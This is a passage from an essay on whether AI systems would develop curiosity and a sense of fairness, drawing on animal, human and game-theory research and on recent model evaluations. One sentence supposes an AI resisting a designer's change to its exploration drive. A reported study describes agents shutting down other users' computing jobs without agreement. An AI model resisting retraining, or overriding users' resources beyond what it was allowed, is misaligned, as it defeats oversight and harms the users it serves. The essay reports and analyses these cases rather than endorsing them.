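In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a lone agent with a drive for novelty did better than one without it. Gwern Branwen argues in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* that animals need such a drive because of their situation. Curiosity develops only if the world has enough novelty, but not so much that what an animal learns is useless before it can act on it. The animal must also be able to benefit from what it learns, live long enough for the benefits to outweigh the effort of learning, and remember what it found. Plants cannot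 act on discoveries and are never curious, and the young are more curious than the old, who have less time to benefit.

Machines can avoid some of these conditions. They can learn from human records, including many videos of people trying foolish things, and so benefit from human curiosity without being curious themselves. They can also practise in simulations, or pool the experience of a large fleet so that every robot learns what one discovers by accident. A little random variation in behaviour may then be enough for effective exploration.

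One method Branwen suggests is posterior sampling, which goes back to William Thompson's work in 1933. The agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and acts as if it were true. Suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery robots and thinks there is a 10% chance that an untested tunnel is the fastest route. About 100 robots draw that hypothesis and drive through the tunnel, while the rest take the usual road. The company combines the results, and by the next day almost all the robots take the better route.

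None of these robots is curious. Branwen compares such agents to "zealous closed-minded fanatics", each of which follows its hypothesis to success or destruction while the population learns from the outcome. The 60 copies of Claude that worked on zeta's zeros explored similarly, most of them following a direction they had been given. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof et al., 2026) uses a related idea in training. The agent writes a short plan before acting on it, so it explores by trying different plans instead of different single actions. It learned to solve tasks too difficult for the original model and did better than agents trained with other exploration methods.

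Posterior sampling chooses among hypotheses that people have already thought of, so it does not explain where new ones come from. Human records also end at the edge of human knowledge, where an AI doing original research would work. Random variation did badly in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and a larger fleet gives only limited help when success takes a long chain of correct moves. Branwen expects AIs to learn curiosity through ordinary training wherever it would bring more reward, especially as they grow larger. Ye and colleagues' small models are a counterexample, but Claude's result is compatible with Branwen's view.

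### Monsters and what they eat

People cannot copy themselves or merge their memories, and they seem to have a built-in drive to learn. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) studied this drive with an online game that 382 people played. In each round a player chose one of four families of cartoon monsters, saw one member, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether the guess was right. In three families the monster's appearance determined its preference, by rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth the answer was random, so there was nothing to learn, as with a noisy television. Everyone played 250 rounds with a free choice of family. About half the players were told to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test, and the rest were given no goal.

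Players' choices depended on how often they had recently been right and on how much that rate had changed. A model that included both factors explained the choices of more than 70% of players better than a model with only one, and it worked about equally well for players who had no goal. Of the players who mainly followed their own improvement, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose whatever they got wrong most often. Players who were instructed to learn spent 37% of their time on the random family, which could not be learned, compared with 23% for the others.

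Younger children behave similarly. In Poli, Meyer and colleagues' (2024) *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, 102 four-year-olds playing a hiding game preferred characters that were new to them and those whose hiding places they were getting better at predicting.

Schmidhuber proposed rewarding machines for improvement thirty years before Ten and colleagues found that people respond to it. This is modest evidence for convergence, because evolution and an engineer arrived at similar solutions to a similar problem. In both cases, though, the learner had limited time and could not work out in advance what was worth studying.

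### The bird and the worm

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and endured electric shocks to reach new ones. Monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Human babies start exploring so soon after birth that they can hardly have learned that it leads to food. Psychologists mostly concluded that evolution had made exploring rewarding in itself.

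Singh and colleagues used a simulation to ask why evolution would do this. A bird lives in a small grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches the worm's location, and its model of the world does not record which corridors it has just checked. The researchers searched for the reward that would lead the bird to eat the most worms in 10,000 steps.

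In one simulation, a bird rewarded only for eating ate about one worm in its life, because it kept expecting food where it had found some before. A bird that moved at random ate about 60. The best reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things the bird had not done recently, and with it the bird ate about 409. In another simulation, food was inside boxes, and the best reward encouraged animals to open boxes even during the first half of their lives, when every box was empty, so that they were ready when food appeared.

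These results show how selection for one thing can produce a strong desire for another. But the bird's desire falls well short of a love of novelty. It will go round the same three corridors for ever, because each becomes attractive again after a while. The researchers also let the search combine only eating and doing things not done recently, so it could not have discovered a better memory.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, compared the built-in drive with calculation. In the same world, over longer runs, a bird with the drive ate 0.0745 worms per step. A planner that kept track of the corridors it had checked and could work out the consequences ate 0.1153. The bird with the drive therefore ate about 65% as much as the planner, with a much simpler mind.

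They also varied how far ahead the bird could plan, in a version where it could see the worm. A bird that could not plan at all moved at random whatever its reward, so the drive did not help it. A bird that could plan eight steps ahead could always reach the worm, so the drive did not help it either. Between these extremes the drive helped a great deal, sometimes as much as planning two steps further ahead. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the benefit of such drives disappears as an agent's limits are removed.

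A limited learner is therefore better off with a built-in drive for novelty when it can act on what it finds but cannot calculate where to look. Even the superintelligence choosing between areas of mathematics could not calculate this, though it could learn from experience instead of relying on such a drive.

A designer might do best to give a new AI a strong drive to explore, then weaken that drive as the AI learned when exploring was useful. Someone who controlled the AI's training could do this easily, unless the AI had already come to want novelty for its own sake and resisted the change.

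## Where fairness comes from and to whom it extends

A sense of fairness can evolve only among creatures that deal with one another, unlike a drive for novelty, which can evolve in a bird alone in a grid. Economists study such dealings with the ultimatum game, in which one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the sum is $20. A responder who cares only about money should accept even $1, because the alternative is nothing. A proposer who cares only about money, and expects the same of the responder, should offer $1 and keep $19.

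People rarely play this way. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, report that most proposers offer between 40% and 50% of the sum, and that about half of responders refuse offers below 30%. Someone who refuses $5 out of $20 gives up $5 to stop the other player from getting $15.

Most of these players lived in industrial societies. Henrich (2000) took the game to the Machiguenga, a people of the Peruvian Amazon who live by hunting, fishing and small-scale farming. Their offers averaged 26%, and responders accepted nearly all of them. *Economic Man in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) compared 15 small-scale societies and found none in which people played like the purely selfish players in the $20 example. The highest average offer, 58%, came from Lamalera, an Indonesian village whose people hunt whales. Whale hunting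 takes a whole crew, and the villagers divide each whale by detailed rules. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some responders refused offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there puts a person in the giver's debt.

People made larger offers in societies where they traded more in markets and gained more by working together. Economic and demographic differences between individuals did not explain how they played. Henrich and colleagues concluded that players often treated the game like the everyday dealings it resembled. The results are evidence against a universal rule of equal division, but an inborn concern with fair shares could still take different forms in different societies.

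### A reputation for refusing

Evolution seems at first to favour selfish players. In Nowak and colleagues' simplest model, the sum is 1, each pair plays once in each role, and a player can make only a high or a low offer, say 0.4 or 0.1. Fair players offer 0.4 and refuse 0.1. Soft players offer 0.4 but accept 0.1. Stingy players offer 0.1 and accept it.

Nobody makes a low offer in a population of fair players, so soft players, who would accept one, do as well as fair players and can become common by chance. A stingy player who meets a soft one keeps 0.9 as proposer and receives 0.4 as responder, for a total of 1.3, while the soft player gets 0.7. Stingy players therefore multiply until nobody else is left.

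The result changes when proposers can learn about responders' past deals. Suppose proposers who normally offer 0.4 sometimes learn that a responder has accepted less, and so offer such responders only 0.3 on average. A soft player who meets a fair one now gets 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, while the fair player gets 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so soft players die out. In a mixture of fair and stingy players, the fair ones take over if they make up more than 30%.

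In a fuller simulation, 100 players could offer and demand any share. When nobody knew about past deals, offers and demands settled near zero. As more players heard about each accepted deal, both rose to nearly half. Players who refused a low offer gave up that share but got better offers later, even from strangers.

The equal split comes partly from a rule that Nowak and colleagues built into their model, under which nobody may demand more as a responder than they would keep as a proposer. They note that without this rule, perfect information would push offers towards the entire sum, because a responder with a reputation for refusing anything less would in effect set the offer.

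### Fairness by chance

Many ultimatum games are anonymous and played only once, so refusing a low offer cannot improve the responder's reputation. Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, suggest that chance could keep such refusals common. In their model, players tend to copy whoever earns more, but they often misjudge who that is. A responder loses very little by refusing a tiny offer, so selection removes the habit slowly. As long as some responders refuse low offers, proposers do better to offer more than the minimum. With the right amount of randomness, offers averaged between 30% and 50% of the total, and the smallest offers responders would accept averaged between 25% and 40%, much as in experiments with people.

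Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, trace most of this result to how the model introduces new behaviour. A player who tries a new strategy picks an offer and a demand at random between 0 and 1, so new offers and demands average one half. Because selection pushes both towards zero, most new picks raise them again. Without selection the averages would be one half, so a modeller can get any average between zero and one half by adjusting the strength of selection. When Akdeniz and van Veelen made each new strategy a small change from the old one, offers and demands fell.

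Akdeniz and van Veelen also looked at how demands vary among responders. If refusals were only mistakes that selection had not yet removed, responders who accept any offer should be the most common, and each higher demand should be rarer than the one below it. Laboratory responders do not follow this pattern. They conclude that a good explanation must include some way that refusing benefits the refuser, as it does when others hear about the refusal.

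### Taking one's cooperation elsewhere

Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, explain fairness as a result of partner choice. Small fish called cleaners eat parasites off larger fish, but some cheat by eating the larger fish's mucus instead. A cheated fish often swims off to another cleaner, so cheats lose customers. The larger fish gets better service by leaving, so this works even if it has no desire for revenge.

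When partners cannot leave, almost any share is better than nothing, so one of them may have to accept a very unfair split, and a "power struggle" is likely to decide who gets what. When both can leave, neither should accept less than the same effort would bring elsewhere. Someone who works three days should therefore get three times as much as a partner who works one day, since otherwise they would do better to take the one-day job three times with other people. Talented people should also get more, since they make any partnership more productive.

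Partner choice matters among people. Medieval European merchants and Jewish jewellers in New York exchanged valuable goods without binding contracts, because a cheat would lose future business. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, people often respond to a quarrel by moving to another camp. Children as young as three give more to a character who did more of the work, and Turkana children in northern Kenya find this as natural as other children do.

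The theory is harder to test where societies disagree about fairness. Baumard and colleagues attribute many of these differences to differing beliefs about who has a right to what. In a commentary published with the paper, David Kirkby, Wolfram Hinzen and John Mikhail object that almost any division is proportional to somebody's idea of rights.

### How an unfair division lasts

The philosopher Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) describes a game in which two players simultaneously demand shares of a cake. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Suppose half a population always demands one third and the other half always demands two thirds. Modest players get a third whomever they meet. Greedy players get two thirds against a modest player and nothing against another greedy one, so they also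 average a third. A newcomer who demands half gets half against a modest player and nothing against a greedy one, which averages only a quarter, so that strategy dies out.

The mixture is also stable. If greedy players become more common, they clash more often and average less than a third of the cake, so their numbers fall again. The players waste a third of the cake on average, and they would all do better if everyone demanded half. Equal division would be stable too, so where a population ends up depends on where it starts. In Skyrms's simulations with a cake of ten slices, about 62% of random starting populations ended with equal division.

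Fair players do better if they can find one another. Suppose every player meets their own kind a fifth of the time and a random member of the population otherwise. Greedy players now clash more often, so the balance shifts to 62.5% modest and 37.5% greedy. A newcomer who demands half averages 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.5 = 0.35, which is more than the third that modest and greedy players average, so demanding half spreads. Partner choice could bring fair players together.

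In *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor shows that visible differences between groups can make unfairness much more stable. Suppose Blues demand two thirds of a cake when sharing with Greens, Greens demand one third when sharing with Blues, and everyone demands half within their own group. Each pair's demands add up to the whole cake, so none is wasted. A Green who demanded half from a Blue would get nothing, and a Blue who demanded only half from a Green would get less. Everyone does best by following the convention, even if the groups differ only in the colour of their hats.

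Minorities are especially at risk. If Greens are a tenth of the population and people meet at random, nine tenths of a Green's dealings are with Blues, but only a tenth of a Blue's are with Greens. Greens therefore learn to deal with Blues much faster than the reverse. If Blues start out making varied demands, Greens may quickly settle on modest demands because these are safe, and Blues may later discover they can ask for more.

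Because AIs and people are easy to tell apart, each group could come to deal fairly with its own members while following a convention that favors one side in dealings between the groups. This could happen without hostility on either side.

### Cucumbers and grapes

If many cooperative species had evolved a concern with fair shares, we might expect AIs that cooperate to develop one too. In 2003 the primatologists Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal trained capuchin monkeys to exchange tokens for food. The monkeys usually accepted cucumber, but when a neighbour got a grape for the same token, some refused to hand theirs over and others threw the cucumber at the experimenter. Researchers call this dislike of getting less than others inequity aversion. *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals*, a review, lists later reports of similar behaviour in macaques, chimpanzees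 and dogs.

A monkey might also refuse cucumber because it has seen a grape and hoped for one. Experimenters can test this by showing the grape without giving it to a neighbour, for instance by putting it in an empty cage. *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) combined the original data from 23 studies, with 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. The odds of refusing were about 29% higher when a partner did better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Animals refused significantly more often when they had seen better food, but among those tests, it made no difference whether a partner received the food.

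The analysis does not settle the matter. It excluded tasks in which animals worked together, as well as the studies of dogs, most of which counted how many commands a dog obeyed before giving up. Some species may also dislike unequal shares only in particular circumstances. Even clear evidence that animals refuse unequal shares would not have shown quite the same behaviour as in humans. *Inequity aversion in dogs*, another review, points out that a person who refuses an unfair offer in the ultimatum game leaves both players with nothing, which removes the inequality. A monkey that refuses its cucumber still leaves its neighbour with a grape, which widens the gap.

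Ritov and colleagues suggest that other cooperative species may rely on dominance to decide who gets what. Baumard and colleagues argue that a species with one kind of joint task, such as hunting a particular animal, needs only a habit suited to that task, while people cooperate in so many ways that they look for partners who are fair in general. AIs that did many kinds of work with changing partners would resemble people in this respect. Still, if a sense of fairness evolved only in humans, their example shows that it can arise but is little evidence of how often it would.

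### When one side needs the other less

Suppose two parties can produce 1 unit of value by working together. Alone, the stronger could produce 0.8 and the weaker nothing. Cooperation adds 0.2, so if they divide the gain equally, the stronger gets 0.9 and the weaker 0.1. If the stronger could produce 0.98 alone, the weaker's share would fall to 0.01, and if the stronger could produce the full unit alone, the weaker would get nothing.

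A reputation for refusing bad offers helps the weaker party only up to a point. If the two parties could produce 1 together and the stronger could produce 0.8 alone, the weaker could hold out for 0.15, but it could never get more than 0.2 by refusing to cooperate. The stronger would accept an equal split, which would leave it with 0.5, only if it cared about the weaker party or had something else to fear from it.

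Partner choice has much the same result, because what people can demand depends on what they could get elsewhere. Guala (2013), in *Bargaining power and the evolution of un-fair, non-mutualistic moral norms*, objects that partner choice explains fairness among foragers and in modern democracies but not the unequal societies that came between them. He thinks bargaining power explains all three.

Baumard and colleagues reply that fairness reflects long-term relationships, not who has the upper hand at the moment. A shop could charge more for snow shovels after a storm, but its customers would stop trusting it, and after a dry winter they would have the upper hand. This is a good reply where power shifts back and forth, but fairness of this kind would not protect a party that will always be weaker, as people might be if AI became far more capable than they are.

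In 1751, the philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures living among people but so much weaker that they could never resist or make anyone feel the effects of their anger. Hume thought that people ought to treat these creatures gently out of humanity, but that justice would not apply to them because it exists for creatures who need something from one another.

### Ann and Bob

An AI might be fair only as a policy towards useful partners, or it might value fairness for its own sake. Baumard and colleagues explain how partner choice could turn the policy into a value. If Bob is fair only when it benefits him and Ann is fair because she thinks it is right, Ann is the safer partner. Bob will cheat when he thinks he can get away with it, so people who can tell the difference will choose Ann.

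Bob also has to be right almost every time he judges that cheating is safe. If he gains 1 each time he cheats but loses 50 in future dealings each time someone finds out, he does worse than Ann once he is caught more than one time in 50. Working out when it is safe to cheat also takes effort. For creatures that often misjudge their chances of being caught and gossip about one another, being honest may be the easiest way to look honest.

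People judge motives as well as actions. In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator choosing between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital $1 million. They disapproved of an administrator who took a long time to decide, even one who finally saved the boy. But an AI could do the same calculation without visible hesitation.

*Evolution of fairness in the divide-a-lottery game* (Kim and Lee, 2023) finds that the value of a fair motive can depend on how well others recognise it. Two players bid for shares of a prize of uncertain size, and both get nothing if together they ask for too much. Players who dislike unequal shares bid less, so they reach agreement more often and earn more than purely selfish players. In the mathematical analysis, this advantage is not robust if players are even slightly unsure what kind of opponent they face.

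Like a trader who knows exactly when cheating is profitable, an AI that rarely misjudged its chances would have little reason to become sincerely fair unless others could inspect its motives. Even a sincere AI might have a narrow idea of fairness. If it had learned to reward partners in proportion to what they contribute, it could keep 90% of the gains, give the weaker party 10%, and believe that it had been perfectly fair.

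### Beyond useful partners

People are often more generous than this. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has to accept the result. Smaldino, Schank and Miller (2015), in *Evolution of fairness in the dictator game by multilevel selection*, call the game's findings the most perplexing on fairness, because dictators give much more than nothing to anonymous players who cannot affect them. Beliefs about rights matter too. When the economist Todd Cherry and his colleagues had dictators earn the money by answering test questions, most gave nothing.

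People also make exceptions to dividing by contribution out of concern for those in need. Warneken, in *From partner choice to equity*, suggests that the willingness to set aside merit to help them is an essential feature of human fairness. Researchers disagree about where this wider concern came from.

Fairness toward strangers could be a kind of mistake. People evolved in small groups where news travelled and strangers were rare, so they may act as though others will find out even in an anonymous experiment. This can explain why people give when nobody is watching, but not why the amounts they offer vary so much between societies, unless each society also teaches its members what others will expect.

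Binmore's *Bargaining and fairness* traces fairness to food-sharing, which it treats as an implicit bargain that insures everyone against hunger. People feed a hunter who comes home with nothing because they might be hungry next, and he may then have meat to share. But if the bargain rests only on self-interest, it covers only those who might someday return the favour, and an AI that could never need help from people would have no reason to join it.

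According to Roberts's (2013) *Competitive morality*, people put effort into moral behaviour to make themselves desirable partners. Helping someone who cannot repay the favour is then especially likely to convince onlookers that the helper would be a good partner. AIs could likewise be kind to people to impress one another, but only if they saw such kindness as a sign of a good partner.

Smaldino and colleagues explain giving in the dictator game by multilevel selection, in which competition between groups can favour groups with generous members. Rand and colleagues point out that this cannot explain fair splits in the ultimatum game, since a group whose members make and accept tiny offers earns as much on average as one that splits equally. Baumard and colleagues add that group competition should make people want the largest total for their group, whereas most experiments find that people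 prefer fair shares. Group competition would also give people little reason to care about outsiders.

Yudkowsky and Soares attribute much of the spread of human concern to accidents of biology and culture, but the philosopher Peter Singer gives reasoning a larger role in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He argues that people who defend their conduct to others have to offer reasons that others could accept, and "because it benefits me" is not one. Once they accept that their own interests count no more than a neighbour's, they need a reason not to extend the same concern to people outside their community, and Singer thinks they will not find a good one.

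Singer's account is the most likely to apply to AI because it depends on reasoning, not on hunger or gossip. But AIs might have to justify themselves only to other AIs, and an agent can follow an argument without caring about its conclusion. For example, Singer's argument extends to animals, but most people who think it is wrong to cheat a stranger still eat meat.

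## What current AI systems appear to value

Language models' training data includes arguments like Singer's and many descriptions of the games economists use to study fairness. When models play these games, they often act as though fairness matters. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) found that models playing the dictator game often had a strong preference for fairness, even though they could have kept everything. But their behaviour also changed significantly with the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. A preference that depends so much on instructions may belong to the role the model is playing.

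Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai (2023) used the ultimatum game to ask language models how people with various surnames would respond to offers. The larger models usually predicted that people would accept equal splits and refuse tiny offers, as real people usually do, while the smaller models' predictions hardly depended on the size of the offer. This shows that a large model can predict how people respond to fair and unfair offers, which it could have learned from text about the game.

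Some models punish unfairness more readily than people do. In *Outraged AI* (2025), people and four language models could give something up to punish an unfair division of 30 units. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as punishing became more expensive. The models punished much more as soon as the split moved from 15:15 to 16:14, but hardly any more as it got worse, and cost affected them less than it affected people. The odds that OpenAI's o3-mini would punish were about 12 times those for a person. If people punished 30% of the time, o3-mini would punish about 83% of the time.

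These models are now old, but the pattern suggests that they learned the rule from human writing better than they learned human conduct. People probably write that cheats deserve punishment more often than they pay to punish them. The models also could not spend the money, so they had nothing real to lose.

### Sharing a budget

Agents that do real work for different users face a harder test of fairness, because being fair to one user can mean doing less for another. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent that served everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent, using five recent models and 77 scenarios. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers wanted to run overnight jobs on a shared computing budget that couldn't cover them all.

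Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 never shut down or shrank another user's job without agreement, while Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.59 times per run. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT models and on Qwen, a Chinese model, did so between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs in which this happened usually completed more valuable work than runs of the same scenario in which it didn't.

Opus 5 also spread the results more evenly among users than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models. The researchers measured this with the Jain index, which is the square of the users' total result, divided by the number of users times the sum of their squared individual results. If four users get 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 of what they wanted, the index is 2.4² / (4 × 1.6) = 0.9. With four users, it is 1 when everyone gets the same and 0.25 when one user gets everything.

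Careful behaviour did not make the teams successful. Opus 5 teams achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single Opus 5 agent that handled all the requests. Most agents in larger teams did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

In another setting, poor coordination could easily be mistaken for unfairness. Agents placed a group order for food or lodging, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The user's agent almost always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had received it before ordering only 47% to 67% of the time. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 attempts with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when rerun without the rule. The agents were still partly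 at fault, since in at least 65% of team runs with each model, some agent made a change that went against the request.

Similar agents can also share resources badly, because agents that reason alike from the same input tend to make the same choice, and sharing often requires different choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services that could together complete eight requests. Giving all nine agents the same random number left more capacity unused than giving each a different one, even though the full set of numbers and prompts was the same in both cases.

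More sophisticated agents don't always share better. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) finds that the effect of sophistication depends on how much of the shared resource there is per agent. When the resource was plentiful, sophisticated agents almost never overloaded it, but when it was scarce, their sophistication worsened collective outcomes. Beren's argument needs scarcity to make agents fair, and this result points the other way, at least for agents that do not evolve.

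### What models choose to do

Some developers now test which tasks their models prefer. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports on tests done before the model's release, describes sets of tasks that Anthropic wrote to differ in only one respect. One of these respects is "generativity", or how far a task calls for invention rather than reproducing existing knowledge. The more inventive the task, the more often Mythos 5.1 chose it, with no sign of levelling off.

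This preference is the closest thing to a love of novelty in a developer's tests, but while Mythos 5 and Opus 5 share it, the other Claude models in the comparison largely lack it. The largest effect common to all the models was an aversion to harmful tasks. If learning in general led to a taste for invention, that taste would probably vary less between models from the same developer.

Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5.1, may also be a poor judge of what is new. In an exercise with biologists, Anthropic found that it was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and overrated minor variations on existing work (quoted by thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). An AI could therefore enjoy inventing things and still mostly produce what already exists.

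*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models from ten companies choices between tasks and made each model do the one it chose. In one experiment, a model could do a certain number of items or twice as many. The tasks were either tedious, such as converting temperatures, or creative, such as inventing metaphors. The models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones of similar length, and the gap was larger for more capable models. *Social Priors* (2026) calls this aversion to tedium the largest known preference in research of this kind.

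A model that chooses short mechanical tasks and long creative ones may seem bored by mechanical work, but it might instead have learned to avoid mistakes. A longer list of temperatures gives it more chances to make a checkable error, while a longer list of metaphors doesn't. Varying the penalty for errors would help to separate the two explanations.

The models' favourite questions were those designed to elicit the kind of text they write when they can write anything. They preferred these to nearly every kind of question that people had actually asked. This result is partly circular, because the models were already likely to write that kind of text. The free writing was not very adventurous. A model labelled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative", and the most common subjects were memory and attention.

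The models differed more when they had free time and tools. Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical pictures such as the Mandelbrot set, a fractal, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models also covered more topics in a session. These sessions are better evidence of curiosity than the essays because nobody told the models to explore, but each lasted at most ten turns.

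### Time is a river

Language models often give similar answers to requests with no right answer, which one might not expect if they valued novelty. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. The paper also gave the models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its average score was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to the same request from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82.

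Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will be somewhat alike. Among pairs that answered the same request with really different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests implies. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so it isn't typical of them, but 80.5% of the answers about time that they collected from 15 newer models still included a river.

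Jiang and colleagues did not collect answers from people, but other researchers have compared models' writing with people's. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with stories people had posted on an internet forum for writers, and found that the models' stories were consistently more alike. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites a study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett that found the same pattern using standard creativity tests. The gap may be widening, since *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) finds that models' answers to open-ended prompts have become more similar since 2023.

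Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied answers from models by changing the prompt. In *IDEAFix* (2026), prompting made individual ideas more novel, but different models' ideas still resembled one another.

These results are weaker evidence about a taste for novelty than they seem. The model had no memory of the other 49 requests when it answered each one, so it could not know that it had already compared time to a river. A person who had to produce one metaphor on the spot might well choose the river too. Boredom depends on remembering the repetition, so a better test would ask for metaphors in a single long conversation and let the model choose between reusing an old one and looking for another.

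### Whose taste?

Developers often have models judge other people's writing, and these judgements reveal the models' own taste. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each example. Ratings from models, and from programs built to predict human approval, matched people's ratings less well where people disagreed among themselves. The vision networks that predict beauty ratings also capture shared taste better than personal taste.

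Language models can disagree badly with experts about the quality of writing. In *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues had creative-writing experts and language models judge the same 48 short stories. None of the models' judgements correlated positively with the experts'. The models dated from 2023, and newer ones may do better. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models also rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. The better a model was at recognising its own writing, the stronger this bias tended to be.

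Models agree with one another on some matters of style. All 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested had similar preferences among questions and preferred well-written ones. This fits Hu's view that models take their sense of beauty from human culture, though Hu adds that they are biased towards wealthy Western societies. The fractals that Opus 4.6 and Gemini drew in their free time also fit this view, because programmers have drawn the Mandelbrot set for fun since the 1980s.

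### Do the preferences hang together?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argued that larger models have fewer inconsistent preferences. An agent's preferences are inconsistent if, for example, it prefers jokes to proofs, proofs to poems and poems to jokes. The researchers offered models many choices between described outcomes and found that the answers increasingly fitted a single scale of value as the models became more capable.

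Wang and colleagues found the same trend with choices the models had to act on. Among their 20 models, more capable models had fewer circular preferences between questions, with a correlation of −0.67. The trend is less certain for work tasks. Some models tended to pick the first option, or the second, regardless of content. When the researchers excluded the models that did this most, the correlation for work tasks shrank to −0.25 and was no longer statistically significant.

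*Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a stricter test. It arranges statements in "ladders" of increasingly strong versions of the same thing and compares every step with the same 30 other statements. If a model likes something, it should choose the stronger versions more often. GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% for coherence, and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3%. Reasoning before answering affected coherence more than model size did.

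A model's choices might also be inconsistent because it applies several standards at once. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) had models compare pairs of jokes, moral dilemmas and factual quantities. It reports that several rankings together predict the models' choices better than a single ranking. People also rank jokes in more than one way, such as by cleverness and by silliness, so this is a weak reason to deny that the models have tastes.

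A more serious problem is that a consistent ranking may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) built rankings of models' preferences that predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. They then offered the preferred outcomes as rewards for better work and found no reliable effect. People usually work harder for rewards they prefer. Choosing an outcome without working harder for it is a long way from wanting it for its own sake.

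### Twenty witnesses who read the same books

Even a stable preference in a language model could be inherited from its training. Wang and colleagues found agreement between models, but this is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks, because the models learned from much of the same text by similar methods.

Wang and colleagues call many of the preferences emergent because developers did not train for them and because some, such as the aversion to tedium, are bad for business. But a preference that developers didn't intend could still come from human text, which is full of complaints about dull work. Testing base models, which have been trained only to predict text, would show which preferences were present before further training, but Wang and colleagues had no access to the base models of the systems they tested.

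Training models to win human approval seems to make their output less varied and less original. Raters reward answers that most people like, which pushes models towards safe choices. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of research on the variety of models' output, cites a finding that people wrote less diverse essays with the help of fully trained models than with base models.

The differences between companies' models also suggest that much of a model's fairness comes from its developers. GPT and Claude agents learned from similar text, yet one group often shut down other users' jobs and the other rarely did. If fairness came automatically with the ability to plan and cooperate, models of similar ability should have behaved more alike.

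### Learners that never read a word

A cleaner test uses agents that learn only from rewards for their actions, in worlds with no human text or ratings. In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, placed pairs of such agents in a simple game where they collected apples and could briefly knock each other out of play. When apples were plentiful, the agents mostly left each other alone. When apples were scarce, they learned to attack, and agents with larger networks attacked more. In a hunting game that rewarded teamwork, agents with larger networks cooperated more, so in both games the more capable agents were better at whatever the game rewarded.

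Edward Hughes and colleagues, also at DeepMind, built fairness in. In *Inequity Aversion Improves Cooperation in Intertemporal Social Dilemmas* (2018), groups of five agents played two games that tempted each agent to take more than was good for the group. In one, apples grew only if somebody spent time cleaning a river. In the other, apples stopped growing back if the agents picked too many. Selfish agents did badly at both. The researchers then changed what each agent was trying to maximise:

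value = own reward − *α* × (average amount by which others are ahead) − *β* × (average amount by which others are behind)

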